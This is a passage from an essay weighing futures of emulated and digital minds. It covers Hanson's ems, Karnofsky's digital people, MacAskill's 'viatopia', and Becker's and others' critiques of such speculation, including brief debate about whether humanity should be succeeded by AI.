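| They would feel, because they reproduce the brain processes behind feeling | Not directly, because AIs may work quite differently |
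| They would start with human memories and friendships | No, though designers might give them something similar |
| The first ones volunteered | No, because an AI doesn't exist before somebody makes it |

You could accept Hanson's case for ems, which starts from the premise that they would have human minds, and still refuse to hand control of the world to AI. You could also object to ems because they would be poor and overworked, but not to machines that feel nothing and do the same work for the benefit of humans.

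Starting as humans doesn't make every em society a good successor. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* pointed out that successionists don't have to maximise anything, and gave the example of replacing every human with a copy of one AI model, Claude 3 Opus. If we replaced everybody with copies of one kind and clever em instead, every mind would be human in origin, but most of us would still be horrified because everyone else would be gone. The difference between ems and AIs could also shrink over time if employers kept editing ems.

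### Karnofsky's digital people

Holden Karnofsky starts from the same technology as Hanson but focuses more on how good or bad the result could be. *The Age of Em* inspired much of his essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), but he finds the book too specific in many places and doesn't expect a real world of digital people to be much like the one it describes. His "digital people" are mainly ems, though the term also covers stranger minds that we would still think of as humanity's descendants. For most of the essay, he assumes that digital people are conscious and have human rights.

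A digital person who controlled her own virtual surroundings would never have to be hungry or ill, and nobody could punch her, because the software could block the blow. But anyone else who controlled her surroundings would have almost unlimited power over her. Karnofsky warns that if the law let server owners run anything on their servers, people could experiment on digital copies of anyone or force them to work.

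The designers of a virtual society might also fix its character permanently. Karnofsky imagines a ruler who programs the environment to return to an earlier state whenever he is about to lose power. Outsiders could destroy the server, but by then it might be light years from anyone who wanted to. A wiser society could use the same method to prevent any dictator from taking power. Karnofsky therefore thinks that decisions in the first years could settle, perhaps irreversibly, whether the future is very good or very bad.

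He also expects copying to help people find out how they want to live. Someone curious about meditation could have a copy try it for several years before deciding whether to start. A lawyer could have one copy raise a family and another devote herself to work, then ask them both about it.

In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky asks you to imagine waking in a hotel room and discovering that you are a temporary copy, made to write half of a report and then stop existing. When you refuse, the original says you can either write your half and then retire among people who run slowly, or carry on at normal speed as a sort of identical twin. If you choose to be a twin, neither of you may ever make a temporary copy again.

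Few of the short-lived copies Hanson calls spurs could count on being offered retirement, because somebody has to pay for it. A copy that works for one subjective day, or 86 seconds of real time, and then retires at a hundredth of its working speed uses about 70 times as much computing in a week of retirement as it did at work. An employer who ends copies avoids this cost, so one who lets them retire will probably lose business unless the law requires everyone to do the same. Karnofsky writes that a good outcome needs at least basic human rights from the start. Hanson mostly describes what happens if people intervene very little, so both could be right about the same technology.

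### Keeping good futures possible

Even if the first decisions matter so much, we may not need to choose a final society before anyone uploads a brain. The philosopher William MacAskill suggests aiming first for a "viatopia" in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay about what to aim for as AI becomes far more capable than people. A viatopia is a society well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody in it knows yet what that future looks like. He compares us to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but knows that a good education will leave her more choices.

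MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which tries to design the ideal society and aim directly for it. People in every generation have been sure they knew what that society was like, and their descendants have found their versions dreadful. He also contrasts it with protopianism, which deals with urgent problems one at a time. He thinks protopianism gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. For example, a government might ban the torture of ems one year and fund their retirement the next, without ever considering how many ems there should be.

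His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition. People should also be able to reflect on their values and debate them in ways that let better arguments win, and a wide range of futures should stay possible. For ems, this might mean allowing a few thousand uploads, guaranteeing that each could stop working without being shut down, and forbidding mass copying while humans and ems worked out what they wanted.

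Keeping options open favours people who want restraint, because ems are easier to add later than to remove. Hanson could reply that waiting also closes options, since a civilisation whose values are drifting may decline before it has decided anything.

Somebody also has to enforce the pause. MacAskill wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn, which again raises the danger of locking in a bad government. In a viatopia, we wouldn't have to choose the final society now, but we would still have to choose who keeps the options open and how to remove them if they abuse their power.

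### Do these scenarios serve the people who promote them?

The science writer Adam Becker thinks such visions have had far too much attention. In *More Everything Forever*, Becker (2025) argues that Silicon Valley's obsessions with escaping death, building superintelligent AI and growing without limit are baseless, and have more to do with the power of a rich few than with preparing for the future. The interview *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!* presents mind uploading as part of the same ideology, which expects technology to solve all of humanity's problems. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) describes a similar dream of technology mending the world and freeing the mind from the body.

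According to a critical summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Becker finds mind uploading fanciful, regards filling space with humans as imperialist, and calls utilitarianism "ethical Taylorism", after the factory managers who timed their workers' movements. The term fits the em society fairly well, because workers there are copied according to their output.

In a favourable review, the political scientist Dave Karpf highlights Becker's complaint that people who argue about the far future make up their probabilities. Becker's example is the claim that a minuscule chance of saving 10⁵² possible future people matters more than saving a billion people today. If the chance is 1 in 10³⁰, the expected number saved is 10²², far more than a billion. If it is 1 in 10⁴⁵, the expected number is only ten million. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these two chances, so we can't use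 the calculation to decide what to do. The same problem affects anyone who would replace humanity with ems because there is, say, a 10 per cent chance that ems can feel.

The objection that the scenario is fantasy matters less for some uses than for others. If nobody ever uploads a brain, Hanson's baseline will be wrong about most of what it describes, and governments that planned for it will have wasted their time. But the example of the lawyers will still show that total pay can rise while wages collapse, and readers can still learn what they value by asking whether they would want the ems' lives.

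Becker's concern about power is strongest when people treat the baseline as inevitable. If nobody can stop a technology, voters have no reason to regulate it and nobody can blame its builders. Hanson may sincerely believe that people overestimate their influence over such matters, but his view is also convenient for whoever owns the hardware. Kulveit, who takes advanced AI very seriously, is just as suspicious of claims to know where history is going.

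Ćirković replies that Becker attacks the study of threats to human survival even though any future, including one Becker would like, depends on our survival. This is a good defence of trying to prevent extinction, but it doesn't show that anyone should spend time on uploads.

A better reply is that the em society doesn't make the rich look good, since owners of capital get richer while most workers earn barely enough to keep running. People worried about oligarchy can use the scenario to ask who would own the hardware, who would hold the ems' files, and what would happen to people who own nothing. Critics who refuse to think about such futures because billionaires like them will leave most of the planning to those billionaires.
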